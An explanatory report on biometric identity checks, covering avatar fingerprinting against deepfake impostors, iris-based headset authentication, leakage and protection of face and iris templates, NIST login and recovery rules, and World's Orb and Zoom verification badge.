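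Even these figures come from favourable conditions. The actors spoke set sentences with prescribed emotions, so their clips are easier to compare than clips from a meeting where somebody mostly listens. A single generator made all the avatars. The impostors were other actors whose recordings the group reused. Like the "zero-effort" impostors in tests of face matching, they were not trying to impersonate anyone.

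### What changed in 2026

Work published in 2026 improved results on familiar avatars and exposed a serious weakness on unfamiliar ones. *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues, 2026) drops the landmarks, which may miss very fine movements. Its network encodes each frame and subtracts the result from that of the next frame. This largely cancels out whatever stays the same, such as the shape of the target's nose, leaving mostly movement. On NVIDIA's data, this method raised the AUC from 0.853 to 0.877. Without the subtraction, the AUC fell to 0.649, and with a single still frame it fell to 0.610, which is good evidence that the useful signal lies in the movement.

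A real call lasts much longer than two seconds, and more footage helps somewhat. When Chapariniya and colleagues lengthened the clips from 16 frames to 128, the AUC rose from 0.813 to 0.891. If each stretch of footage were independent evidence, eight times as much would have raised the AUC above 0.99, under the same bell-curve assumption. Part of the shortfall is an artefact, because many of the source recordings are shorter than 128 frames and the software fills the gap by repeating the last frame. The rest is probably real, because two people who move alike in one second tend to move alike in the next.

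Tests on NVIDIA's data may also overstate how well the methods work. Chapariniya and colleagues cite another group's finding that such software can pick up differences between the source collections instead of between drivers. An actor in a studio recording is easy to tell from someone on a home webcam, whatever their mannerisms.

A new generator is a much bigger problem. Prashnani and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.83 on generators that were not in their network's training data, and Chapariniya and colleagues got 0.83 to 0.87 in a similar test. Both used the same three generators, which are now old. The Madrid group then built a larger collection of 66,069 videos covering 109 people, using three modern generators that work in quite different ways. In *Leveraging Avatar Fingerprinting*, Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Gomez and colleagues (2026) conclude that these avatars do preserve a person's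 way of moving, but that current systems remain highly sensitive to a change of generator or source recordings.

A public competition, Who Is Behind the Avatar, put numbers on the problem. Ogata, Yoshiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Unveil the Mask*, describe an entry from the University of Osaka that combines landmarks with differences between frames. In training they also distorted the timing and smoothness of the movements at random, to prepare the network for generators it had not met. The competition separates clips of people speaking from clips of people listening:

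| Clips compared | AUC, generators seen in training | AUC, new generators |
|---|---|---|
| Both speaking | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Both listening | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| One speaking, one listening | 0.85–0.88 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The competition's two baseline systems fell to between 0.52 and 0.53 on new generators, barely better than chance. One of them was the method of Chapariniya and colleagues, which had seemed to handle a change of generator well. The most likely explanation is that the three older generators distort movement in similar ways, which made switching between them an easy test. Even the 0.64 slightly overstates how well a real service would do, because Ogata and colleagues submitted one set of models for familiar generators and another for new ones. A service would have to know which kind of generator made an avatar before choosing which set to use.

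A company that makes its own avatars does know, so the AUC of 0.90 applies to it. By the earlier conversion, a system with that AUC would still reject about 97% of owners at NIST's false match rate.

None of these experiments included an impostor who had practised the target's mannerisms, so nobody knows how much worse the figures would be against one. Chapariniya and colleagues list attackers who adapt to the check as an open problem. The NVIDIA and Madrid groups assume that personal ways of moving are hard to copy. That may be true of a human mimic, but their data cannot test it.

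Software that moves like a particular person may also become an ordinary product. In *Who Is There With Me?*, a 2026 position paper, Zhang, Nam and Kim propose storing a profile of how a user gestures and looks around. The system would compare a live user with the profile before handing over control of the avatar, and would use the same profile to animate an AI stand-in when the user is away. They have built nothing yet. If such a stand-in worked as intended, it would move like its owner even when the owner was away, so movements that matched the profile would no longer be evidence that the owner was present.

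### Checking the person in the headset

A headset has a more direct source of evidence, because its cameras point at the wearer. *Universal Facial Encoding of Codec Avatars from VR Headsets* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a working call system, built at Meta, in which the cameras of a consumer headset drive a photorealistic avatar in real time. The cameras capture only parts of the face, at steep angles. Software turns these views into a code for the expression, and the receiving headset uses the code to animate the avatar.

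The code is meant to describe an expression the same way for everyone. This lets the system work for people it has never seen, but it also lets one wearer's expressions animate another person's avatar, as Bai and colleagues demonstrate. The animation itself does not tie the wearer to the likeness, so the system needs a separate check of who is wearing the headset. The comparison with earlier methods, on more than 250 people, measured how faithfully the system reproduced expressions, not whether it could identify the wearer.

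Such a check could compare the wearer's face with the avatar's face, or compare the wearer's face or iris with a template from enrolment. The iris is the natural choice because the headset covers part of the face. Apple's Vision Pro, on sale since 2024, already uses iris recognition to unlock the device, and it can make a photorealistic avatar of its owner. But Zhang and colleagues note that headset authentication mostly covers access, such as logging in, and does not establish whether the avatar's later behaviour still fits the registered user. The other people on a call need evidence, in a form they can check, of who is wearing the headset now.

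### An iris check with a fresh challenge

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Secure Authentication Framework to Guarantee the Traceability of Avatars in Metaverse*, designed a protocol that would give them such evidence. A user first registers with an identity provider, which checks the person's real identity and signs a token containing an iris template and a public key. When two avatars meet, the exchange runs as follows:

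1. The first avatar presents its token and a signature that links its visible identity to the key.
2. The second checks them and sends back a random number as a challenge.
3. The first user's headset captures an iris sample, hides the challenge in the iris data as a watermark, and signs the result with the private key.
4. The second user's software extracts the challenge, compares the iris with the template and checks the signature.

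A recording of an earlier exchange would fail the check because it would contain the wrong challenge. The user doesn't have to do anything, and the check can run again at any point in the conversation.

The signature is an unusual one, called a chameleon signature. The user's private key is a number *x*, and the public key is *y* = *g*^(1/*x*), where *g* is a public starting value. At registration the user fixes a value *h*. To sign a new message, which the software first converts to a value *m*, the user computes

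*R* = (*h*/*m*)^*x*

Anyone can then check that

*e*(*R*, *y*) = *e*(*h*/*m*, *g*)

The function *e*, called a pairing, multiplies the exponents of its two inputs. On the left, the *x* in *R* cancels the 1/*x* in *y*, leaving the right-hand side. Only someone who knows *x* can feasibly produce an *R* that passes. One registered value can therefore support any number of signatures, for both new avatars and new iris samples.

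Yang and colleagues implemented the cryptography and timed it. A mutual check between two avatars took less than a second on a PC or a phone and about two seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. They simulated the iris part using two public sets of iris images. Hiding a 128-bit challenge in the data barely changed the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. None of the images came from a headset, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the protocol would cope with drooping eyelids, odd camera angles or a headset that sits slightly crooked.

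The watermark also proves less than it seems to. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to put a fresh challenge into old iris data, and they rely on the private key to stop anyone else from signing the result. The exchange therefore proves that the key's holder responded just now. It shows that the right eye was in the headset only if the headset's software can be trusted to use a live capture. In practice, the protocol would also need liveness detection and something like device attestation.

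The design also reduces privacy. It publishes each user's token, including the template, on a blockchain that anyone can read, and it sends iris data to the people the user meets. The headset could instead do the comparison itself and send only a signed result. This would disclose much less, but the other side would have to trust the headset. Eye-tracking cameras can also capture iris images when no identity check is running.

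### What each approach has to trust

A movement check needs only the video, so the person receiving a call can run it without help from the caller's device. This is a major practical advantage over a headset check, which depends on equipment controlled by the person under suspicion.

| | Movement in the video | Check at the headset |
|---|---|---|
| What it must trust | The generator reproduces movement faithfully, the reference clips really show the owner, and an impostor cannot move like the owner | The headset's cameras, software and key are sound, and the enrolment was honest |
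| Evidence so far | AUC of about 0.70 to 0.90 with familiar generators and 0.64 with new ones | Working avatar systems, but the iris protocol only in simulation |
| Change of wearer during a call | Can notice in principle, but with many errors | Notices only if the check repeats |
| Stylised avatars | Doubtful, and untested in these experiments | Works if it compares the wearer with an enrolled template |

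For an important account, the headset check is a better basis than a movement check. It depends on confirming that a live person is present and that the device can be trusted, but these are well-known problems with existing defences and tests. Iris matching is also accurate enough to meet NIST's limits when the images are good. A movement check would have to become much more accurate before its other assumptions mattered.

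The difference is greatest for stylised avatars, such as a cartoon fox. Comparing the wearer's face with the avatar's is useless there, because the two are not supposed to match. A comparison with an enrolled template works as well for a fox as for a photorealistic double, and the protocol of Yang and colleagues does not use the avatar's appearance. Movement checks are less certain to work on stylised avatars, because all the experiments above used photorealistic heads and a simple cartoon face may drop the small movements that distinguish one driver from another.

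Some of that information survives in the data that animate the avatar. Chapariniya and colleagues cite two studies that recognised people well from such abstract facial data alone, so a platform that handles the data could check drivers even when the avatar is a fox. *MoSign* (2026), a proposal to authenticate anonymous VR users through a watermark in their motion, cites earlier work that identified individuals among more than 50,000 VR users by their head and hand movements. A platform that can verify a driver in this way can also recognise someone who chose a cartoon avatar to stay anonymous.

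## How face and iris data leak, and what protects them

If a thief steals a bank's face or iris templates, customers can't replace their faces or irises the way they could replace a stolen password. They also show the same face to every bank, though they could use a different password at each. Some laws require deletion, but deleting the bank's copy doesn't remove copies that have already been stolen.

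A thief can find photos of most people's faces online without hacking anything. Irises are harder to obtain, so how well they work as a safeguard depends on how much usable iris texture leaks through ordinary photographs, headset cameras and AI models trained on iris images.

### Irises in online portraits

Donida Labati, Piuri and Scotti (2026), in *Iris Recognition from Websites and Social Media*, review how well software can read an iris from a published photograph. They know of only one public collection of such images, which contains 3,286 eye images cropped from 1,643 high-resolution portraits of 400 people. The people in them were not posing for an iris scan, and many of the images have reflections, drooping eyelids, blur or heavy compression.

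Matching methods developed for iris scanners had an equal error rate of 18.97% on these eyes, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. At that threshold, a search through the 400 people would wrongly match about 76 of them, so the average portrait is of little use for identifying anyone by the iris.

Some portraits show the iris much more clearly than the average. When a neural network first discarded the poor images, one matcher's equal error rate fell from 18.5% to 11.8%. In an earlier study that Donida Labati and colleagues cite, the classic IrisCode method identified people with high certainty in more than 25% of the samples. A person's exposure therefore depends mainly on whether one sharp, well-lit close-up of them exists. Even an old photo is enough, because iris texture is stable for life. People with dark eyes are less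 exposed, because ordinary photographs use visible light, which shows less of the texture in dark irises.

The 25% figure comes from a collection that contains only high-resolution portraits, so it does not mean that a quarter of social media users have exposed their irises. The tests also compared portraits with other portraits, while iris scanners enrol people in near-infrared light. *Synthetic Iris Image Databases and Identity Leakage* (Sawilska and Trokielewicz, 2025) describes a generative model that can narrow this gap by translating eye images between visible and infrared light. The model helped cut the equal error rate from 23.3% to 5.5% on one research collection, but only from 27.3% to 15.9% on another.

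One remedy is to replace the iris in a portrait with a synthetic one of the same colour before posting it. The picture still looks natural, but the iris texture is not that of a real person. This cannot protect portraits that are already online. Donida Labati and colleagues know of only four studies on protecting irises in pictures.

### Eye-tracking cameras

A headset camera has none of a portrait's disadvantages, because it sits a few centimetres from the eye and uses near-infrared light, like an iris scanner. John, Jörg and colleagues tested what such a camera reveals in *The Security-Utility Trade-off for Iris Authentication and Eye Animation* (2020). They used eye-tracking glasses with cameras of only 320 by 240 pixels, which they consider similar to those in headsets. Fifteen people looked straight at the camera for five seconds at a time.

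On average, 79% of comparisons between frames of the same eye matched, ranging from 42% to 99% across the 15 people. The threshold was strict enough that only about 1 in 80,000 comparisons between different people matched. All the images came from one device and a short session, so matching them with an enrolment on another scanner would probably be harder.

Blur can protect the iris without stopping eye tracking, because eye tracking and iris recognition use different parts of the picture. Eye tracking uses the positions of the pupil and the bright reflections on the eye, which are fairly large shapes. An IrisCode depends on fine texture, which disappears first as the picture gets blurrier. In an earlier study with five people, the same research group blurred the images in software until iris recognition matched none of the frames, and the error in measuring gaze stayed below 1.5 degrees.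 But blurring in software starts with a sharp image, which someone could intercept.

In 2020 the group instead put the camera out of focus by moving it about 8 millimetres further from the eye, so it never captured a sharp image. The share of comparisons that matched fell from 79% to 7%, while the average gaze error rose only from 1.4 to 1.7 degrees. For six of the 15 people, no blurred frames matched, but for one person 27% still did.

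Blurred images matched other blurred images but not sharp ones. A thief would struggle to use them to match a template from a proper scanner, but they might still show that the same person had worn two headsets. John and colleagues also used gaze data from the blurred images to animate an avatar's eyes, and viewers did not notice the effect of moderate blur.

This remedy conflicts with the headset check described in the previous section, which needs a sharp image of the iris to confirm who is driving an avatar. A lens with adjustable focus might focus for the check and blur the image afterwards. Alternatively, the headset could keep the images in its own processor and pass only the direction of gaze to apps, but the wearer would have to trust the manufacturer to do so.

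### Irises inside generative models

Researchers generate synthetic irises partly to avoid sharing pictures of real people, but Sawilska and Trokielewicz report that this does not always work. In one experiment, researchers trained a generator on real irises and compared its output with the training images. Some of the generated irises matched real people's almost perfectly, and longer training produced more of these matches.

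Another group used the same type of generator and found no significant leakage. Sawilska and Trokielewicz suggest that the generator's design may itself reduce leakage, but the first experiment is evidence against that. The training data and the length of training probably matter more, so developers need to test each trained model.

Developers can penalise a generator during training whenever its output comes too close to a real iris. They can also compare every generated image with the training set and discard the matches. One team generated 5,000 images from pictures of 17 infants, discarded those that resembled a real eye too closely, and kept 1,000 images of 500 invented infants. This filtering protects the real infants when the collection is published, but anyone who obtains the generator can still produce unfiltered images.

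Safe synthetic data is also slightly less useful for training. Detectors of patterned contact lenses had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 when trained only on filtered synthetic images, compared with 0.97 when trained on the same number of real ones.

In a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, *Biometric Leakage from Generative Models and Adversarial Iris Swapping*, Michalak (2025) found the same kind of leak in a widely used image generator. After further training on the irises of 100 people, the generator produced images that recognition software matched to people in that group. Michalak also used a second model to place one person's iris in a picture of another person's eye. These swaps fooled recognition software in up to 100% of cases when the datasets were similar and up to 70% when they were different.

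Michalak had trained the neural networks behind those two figures. The 100% comes from tests against the same recogniser used to train the swapping model, an advantage few real attackers would have. The 70% is for the most successful attacker, and the average was about 40%. A conventional matcher based on iris codes accepted the swaps for only 11% of victims on average. Michalak ran all the comparisons on stored image files, without a live camera. The success rates measure only matching, not whether a swapped image would pass liveness detection.

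### From a template back to a face

A face template can reveal what a person looks like, even though its 512 numbers mean nothing to a human reader and so seem safer to store than a photograph. *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026) cites several studies that rebuilt an approximate face from such numbers, and others that estimated the person's sex, race, age or hair colour from them.

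*LBFTI* (2026) presents a method for rebuilding a face in fine detail from a stolen template. The attacker must also be able to submit other pictures to the same recognition software and see the templates it returns. The attack succeeds if the rebuilt face scores above the system's threshold. Researchers are still working on such methods. *GMoE-FTI* (2026) aims for one that works universally, and *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators.

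A service can make the attack harder by never returning templates to anyone who submits a picture. That helps less if the attacker can buy or download the same recognition software.

Researchers have also rebuilt irises from iris codes, in work that Sawilska and Trokielewicz trace back to 2011. An iris code lacks some of the information in the original picture, but the rebuilt iris only has to produce a similar code, even if it looks different from the original.

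### Three aims of protection

Services protect passwords by storing a hash of each one, the output of a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. At login, the service hashes whatever the user types and checks that the two hashes are identical. This method fails for faces and irises because two captures of the same face or iris always differ slightly, and a good hash function turns slightly different inputs into completely different outputs.

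Template protection tries to provide the benefits of a hash while still tolerating small differences. It has three aims:

- **Irreversibility:** nobody can recover the original template, or the face or iris behind it, from the protected version.
- **Unlinkability:** nobody can tell that protected templates in two databases belong to the same person.
- **Renewability:** after a leak, the service can cancel the protected template and make a different one from the same face or iris.

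Renewability is the closest equivalent to changing a password, but only the stored record changes. Someone who has a good photograph of the face, or has already recovered the original template, can still use it after the service issues a new record.

### Revocable transforms

One approach scrambles each template with a key that differs from person to person, in such a way that software can compare the scrambled versions directly. PolyProtect, a published method for faces, takes the numbers in a template five at a time and turns each group into a single number:

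*p* = *c*₁*v*₁^*e*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂^*e*₂ + *c*₃*v*₃^*e*₃ + *c*₄*v*₄^*e*₄ + *c*₅*v*₅^*e*₅

The *v*s come from the template. The *c*s are whole numbers between −50 and 50, and the *e*s are the numbers 1 to 5 in some order. Together, the *c*s and *e*s form the person's key. If a protected template leaks, the service chooses a new key and computes a new template.

PolyProtect is hard to reverse because many different inputs can give the same stored result. In a smaller, invented formula, *p* = 3*a* + 2*b*², a result of 1.4 could come from *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5, from *a* = 0.46 and *b* = 0.1, or from infinitely many other pairs. PolyProtect turns a 512-number template into as few as 103 numbers, which gives an attacker 103 equations with 512 unknowns.

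However, the attacker only needs an answer close enough to match. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues tested this on protected templates of 604 people. They assumed the attacker knew the method and everyone's key, as might happen if someone stole the whole database. A program searched for a template that gave the same protected result. The attack counted as a success if the recovered template matched the original at an FMR of 1 in 1,000.

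With random keys, the attack succeeded in 68.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the settings, the recognition network and the set of faces. The mathematical argument was correct but gave almost no protection in practice.

The group then chose the keys more carefully. Before storing a template, the software attacks it and discards the key if the attack works, repeating this until it finds a key that resists. The table shows the results for the setting that the group recommends, in which neighbouring groups of five numbers overlap by three:

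| | Random keys | Selected keys |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that recovered a matching template | 97.9–100% | 0.4–4.4% |
| Genuine comparisons rejected | 0.1–1.1% | 0.9–8.5% |

This is a large improvement, but it has drawbacks. The worst rejection rate came from infrared pictures taken inside a car, which suggests that the method works least well when the images are poor. Finding a suitable key took 26 to 30 minutes per person on average, and the software discarded more than 400 keys in the process. In a database of a million people, a success rate of 0.4% to 4.4% would still expose 4,000 to 44,000 of them.

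The low rates also apply only to the attack that the software used to choose the keys. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues made that attack stronger than the one in the original PolyProtect work by changing how the program measures closeness. They accept that someone may find an even stronger one.

They also measured unlinkability on a scale from 0, where nobody can link two templates of one person, to 1, where anyone can. PolyProtect scored between 0.17 and 0.26, and choosing the keys carefully made little difference. A thief with two databases would therefore have only weak evidence about which records belong to the same person.

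### Comparing templates that nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Comparing two face templates mostly involves multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results, so a server can do it on encrypted templates. The server gets an encrypted score that only the holder of the decryption key can read. A thief who copies the server's database can't read any of it.

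The weak point is the decryption key, because anyone who steals it along with the database can read every template. The calculations are also much slower than ordinary ones. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues rejected this method for a project on distributing humanitarian aid because it was too slow and because nobody could guarantee the key's safety in a volatile setting.

Secret sharing divides each template between several organisations, so there is no single decryption key. For example, to split the four-bit iris code 1011 between two organisations, the software generates a random string, 0110, and gives it to the first. The second gets 1101, which has a 1 wherever the code and the random string differ. Each share alone looks random, but combining them recovers the code.

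The organisations can also compare codes without putting them back together. Suppose a newcomer's code is 1001, divided into 1100 and 0101. Each organisation marks the positions where its two shares differ:

- First organisation: 0110 and 1100 give 1010
- Second organisation: 1101 and 0101 give 1000

These two results differ only in the third position, as do the original codes. In a real system, the organisations use a further protocol to count the disagreements without learning where they are. This takes many more messages than an ordinary comparison.

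World divides its iris codes in a similar way. The protection fails if the organisations collude or if someone breaks into enough of them. It starts only after the software has divided the code, so it cannot stop someone from copying the image in the scanner. Like every method in this part of the system, it also cannot stop a thief from using a photograph obtained elsewhere.

### Matching on the phone

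The simplest way to avoid leaks from a central database of faces is to store each person's template on their own phone and compare faces there. A thief then has to attack phones one by one. Temoshok and colleagues recommend local comparison because an attack on a central system could affect far more people. If a service does compare centrally, they require it to authenticate the sensor or device before the capture and to send the biometric data over a protected channel.

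Local matching cannot replace deduplication, because a phone cannot check whether its user has enrolled on another phone under another name. A system that promises one account per person therefore needs the encrypted or divided templates described above, though a bank that only wants to recognise its customers at login does not need them.

### What a key in the phone changes

NIST's rules for logins (Temoshok et al.) state that "biometric characteristics do not constitute secrets", because other people can often obtain them online or without consent. This is one reason the rules accept a biometric only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a phone. Another is that a biometric comparison yields a probability, while a password or key is either right or wrong. The rules also cite the shortage of products with template protection, which could make biometrics revocable, and the new privacy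 risks created by central storage.

In the phone login described at the start, the phone sends the service a signature but no face data, and erases the new capture. The service checks the signature with a public key it stored when the user registered the phone. A stolen template or a perfect deepfake therefore gives a thief nothing the service would accept. The next table compares this login with a service that accepts a face alone, which NIST does not allow for logins.

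| What the thief has | Service that accepts a face alone | Service that requires a key in the phone |
|---|---|---|
| A good copy of the face | May get in from anywhere | Cannot log in without the phone |
| The service's login database | Templates, which may yield faces | Public keys, which cannot sign anything |
| The phone, but no copy of the face | Gains little | Has to get past the face check or guess the PIN |
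| The phone and a good copy of the face | May get in | May get in |

The last row shows that liveness detection is still necessary with the key. NIST recommends that login systems accept fewer than 7% of attacks with a fake, and it allows up to ten consecutive failures before the phone must impose a delay. At exactly 7%, an attacker who held the phone would have a 52% chance of success within ten tries if each try were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because a fake that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. The main protection is still that the attacker has to steal a particular person's phone, which is much harder to do to thousands of people at once.

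The key also helps against fake websites. A site that imitates a bank can ask visitors for a selfie and keep it, and visitors cannot change their faces afterwards. If the login key is tied to the bank's web address, as it is under the widely used WebAuthn standard, the phone will not give the fake site a signature that the real bank would accept.

### Losing the phone

The most secure keys cannot leave the device, so the owner loses the key along with the phone. The service then has to decide whether someone with a new phone is the account's owner, and this is the question the key had settled. Temoshok and colleagues recognise four general methods of recovery:

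| Method | What the person must have |
|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | A long random code, issued earlier and kept offline |
| Issued recovery code | Access to a postal address, email account or phone number on record |
| Recovery contact | A trusted person who receives a code and passes it on |
| Repeated identity check | The identity document and the right face, as when opening the account |

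To recover an ordinary account with two-factor login, a person needs two codes obtained by different methods, or one code and another means of login that still works. If the service checked the person's identity at the start, they can repeat that check instead.

That last option brings back the problem that the key had removed. A thief without the phone cannot sign anything, but can claim that the phone is lost and submit a face instead. If the service kept a biometric sample or a copy of the document from the first check, NIST allows it to repeat only the step that links the person to that evidence. The security of the account then depends on how well the service detects fakes and injected video, however strong the key is.

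Account recovery can also require a service to keep biometric data, even if every normal login takes place on the user's own device. For accounts at NIST's highest levels of both identity checking and login security, recovery must include a comparison with the biometric that staff originally collected in person.

Services must notify the account owner of every recovery and must support at least two addresses for these notices. A notice may reveal a fraud soon after it happens but doesn't prevent it. A better approach is to make recovery rare. Temoshok and colleagues advise services to encourage people to register at least two means of login, so that someone who loses a phone can use a second key to register a new phone. Neither a second key nor a recovery code kept in a drawer can be copied from a photograph on social media, as a face can.

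Synced passkeys, which NIST added to its guidelines in 2025, are a more convenient solution. A cloud service copies these login keys to all of a person's devices, so a new phone can receive the old key. NIST does not allow them at its highest level of login security, because a key that can be copied is easier to steal. They also make recovery depend on the cloud account. If its provider lets people back in after a weak face check, every service that relies on those keys becomes vulnerable too.

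## World's iris scan and its badge for video calls

World, known as Worldcoin until 2024, combines most of the parts described so far. It has its own iris scanner, searches for repeat enrolments, splits iris codes between institutions and keeps a key on each member's phone. Alex Blania and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, founded it, and their company, Tools for Humanity, is its main developer. World offers proof of personhood, which doesn't require a legal name. In October 2026 it also began general sales of a badge that marks people on Zoom video calls as human.

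World had enrolled 17.9 million people by April 2026, or roughly one in 450 worldwide, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). About 1.1 million of them were in North America. Tiago Sada, the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, said that members had used their credentials 150 million times, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it*. That averages about eight uses per member since the project began, so many members probably rarely use the credential.

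### From the Orb to the phone

World's scanner, the Orb, is a sphere about the size of a football. To enrol, a person installs World's app, visits an Orb and looks into it while it photographs their face and both irises. Software inside the Orb checks whether a living person is present and computes the iris code.

Outsiders have little evidence of how often these spoof checks fail. None of the public tests described earlier covered the Orb. Trail of Bits, a security company, reviewed the Orb's software for the project in 2023, but that kind of review looks for programming and design flaws and doesn't measure how many fake eyes get through. Blockworks' *Worldcoin continues gradual open sourcing by sharing Orb core code* reports that the project left out the code for fraud checks when it published the Orb's core software. Attackers would study that code too, but World could publish an APCER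 for printed eyes, artificial eyes and patterned lenses without revealing how the checks work.

The Orb signs its result with a key held in its own hardware, so the rest of the system can reject an iris code that did not come from an Orb. This is a strong defence against injection, but it also means the system accepts whatever an Orb signs.

The Orb then encrypts the images and the data computed from them, sends them to the person's phone and deletes its own copy. World calls this arrangement Personal Custody. According to Worldcoin's *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits* (2024), the Orb previously deleted this information by default, though people could choose to share it to help improve the project. Under Personal Custody, the company has no collection of photographs to lose, but each member's phone now holds a sharp picture of their eyes, and someone could steal or infect that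 phone. World accepted that risk because it needed a reference picture of the face for later checks.

### Searching for an earlier enrolment

Before World accepts a newcomer, it has to compare their irises with those of everyone already enrolled. *The Orb's Eye*, an article by Annett, Keagle and Giordano from the US National Defense University, gives the length of World's iris code as 12,800 bits, about six times that of Daugman's. The extra length doesn't make the code six times as distinctive, because neighbouring bits still depend on one another. The World ID is a credential on the phone, separate from the iris code, which no website receives, though the article treats the two as the same thing.

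The search runs on divided codes, using an extension of the secret sharing described earlier. The software writes each usable bit as +1 or −1 and each masked position as 0. It multiplies two codes position by position and adds up the results. The sum equals the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, so

Hamming distance = (usable bits − sum) ÷ (2 × usable bits)

In a three-party scheme, every number becomes three shares. Suppose one stored bit is +1. The software picks a random number, say 4, and gives the three parties the values of 1 + 4*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 5, 9 and 13. A newcomer's bit is −1 and the random number is 3, so the shares of −1 + 3*x* are 2, 5 and 8. Each party multiplies its own two shares, which gives 10, 45 and 104. The product of two straight lines is a parabola, and three points are enough to find its value at *x* = 0:

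3 × 10 − 3 × 45 + 104 = −1

The answer is −1, so the bits disagree, and no party has seen either bit. In a real system, the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so no one can learn anything from the size of a share. Each party also adds up all the positions before anyone combines results.

The protection fails if the parties collude. In the example, two parties who pooled their shares of the stored bit, 5 and 9, could extend the line back to *x* = 0 and read off +1. In a May 2024 announcement on Business Wire, World claimed "perfect information-theoretic security" for the first divided system, which is a fair description only of what a single share reveals.

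World introduced the current version of its system, anonymized multi-party computation (AMPC), in May 2025. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) reports that the system no longer exposes Hamming distances during a search. Exact distances leak information because they show how close each newcomer's iris code is to every member's. The system can keep the distance divided too and reveal only whether it falls below the threshold. AMPC can make up to 50 million comparisons a second. At that rate, a search through 18 million members takes about a third of a second if one comparison covers both eyes.

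Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* suggests that iris scanners may wrongly reject people who have drunk alcohol, which it says dilates the pupil. In World's search, the same failure to match would let a member enrol twice.

### Who holds the iris codes now

The iris codes are split into pieces, and Tools for Humanity, the company that makes the Orb, does not hold them. According to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*, in 2025 the blockchain company Nethermind stored the database and ran the matching with the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and a research centre at UC Berkeley. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation ran any of the machines. World says it deleted the whole iris codes it held before May 2024.

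The list of operators may change. TACEO, an Austrian company that helped build the matching system, launched a wider network for private computation in March 2026. The Next Web's *Austrian startup TACEO launches a network that runs sensitive computation* lists Nethermind and a faculty of the Czech Technical University among the network's operators. Biometric Update's *Taceo Network enables private shared state for hosting sensitive parts of workflow* describes the network as the infrastructure behind World ID.

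Least Authority's *World* (2024) covers two independent reviews of the matching protocol, finished in April and November 2024. The second covered a new version that uses three parties instead of two and divides the codes differently. Both reviews came before AMPC launched, and neither was an audit of the Orb.

### What a website receives

When someone enrols, their phone creates a secret number and computes a public number from it. If the search finds no earlier enrolment, World adds the public number to a list of verified members. The member can later give a website a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows they know the secret number behind one of the public numbers on the list and reveals nothing else, including which public number is theirs.

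That alone would let one member open a thousand accounts, since every proof looks equally anonymous. The phone therefore also sends a value called a nullifier. In the basic design it is

nullifier = hash(secret, website, action)

If a member signs up twice at one website, the site receives the same nullifier both times and refuses the second attempt. Another website receives a different nullifier, and the two sites cannot tell that both nullifiers come from one person. World revised the system in April 2026 to allow several keys per member, and ChannelLife reports that nullifiers now work only once, to strengthen anonymity. A site may still recognise someone through an email address or a payment card.

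| Party | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Orb | Pictures of the face and eyes, which it deletes after sending them to the phone |
| Member's phone | The signed pictures, the data computed from them and the secret keys |
| Each matching operator | A share of the iris code, which looks random, and its part in the search |
| Tools for Humanity | By its own account, neither the pictures nor the undivided iris code |
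| Website | The proof and the nullifier, but no name, face or iris code |

Nobody can confirm the fourth row from the mathematics, because it depends on the Orb running the software Tools for Humanity says it runs. The company's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026) describes the company as processing data when someone verifies with an Orb, because it is responsible for what happens inside the device even if the pictures never reach its servers.

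### Who is using the account today

The Orb scans a person's iris once, at enrollment. Later checks depend on keys that work for whoever controls the phone. A website that accepts a World ID two years later can tell that a unique human enrolled and that someone now has that person's key, but not whether they are the same person. This problem came up when World presented its design to a standards group in May 2025, and W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Weekly 2025-05-06* (2025) list real-time authentication among the challenges discussed.

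World's answer is Face Auth, which it first piloted in September 2024. The member takes a selfie, and the phone compares it with the picture the Orb took of their face at enrolment. The Orb signed that picture, so a thief cannot simply replace it with their own. Because the comparison happens on the phone, World does not need a database of faces.

Face Auth closes much of the gap, but its evidence is weaker than the Orb's. Enrolment scans the iris with a controlled scanner and infrared light. The later check uses the face and an ordinary phone camera, so it has the problems that the US tests found with liveness detection on phones and is also exposed to injection. The Orb's signature covers only the picture taken at enrolment, not the new one. Identical twins could use each other's World IDs, even though the Orb had correctly enrolled them as two people.

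### The badge on a Zoom call

Zoom began offering World's check in a limited beta in April 2026. Abrams (2026), in *World launches World ID suite for banks*, reports that it became generally available on 18 October, as part of a package for banks and other financial firms. The check adds a third picture to Face Auth. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, describes the "3-way match" from World's own sales material:

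1. The app takes the signed face picture from the Orb.
2. It takes a live selfie of the person holding the phone.
3. It compares both with frames from the person's Zoom video.

If all three match, everyone on the call can see a badge on the person's video tile. Zoom says that neither it nor the other participants receive any of the underlying data.

The third picture helps catch an impostor whom Face Auth alone would miss, who may well be a real person with their own World ID. Their selfie would match their Orb picture, but not a video in which they appear as the finance director. The check therefore compares the target on screen with the driver at the phone. It uses appearance instead of movement, which makes it far more accurate.

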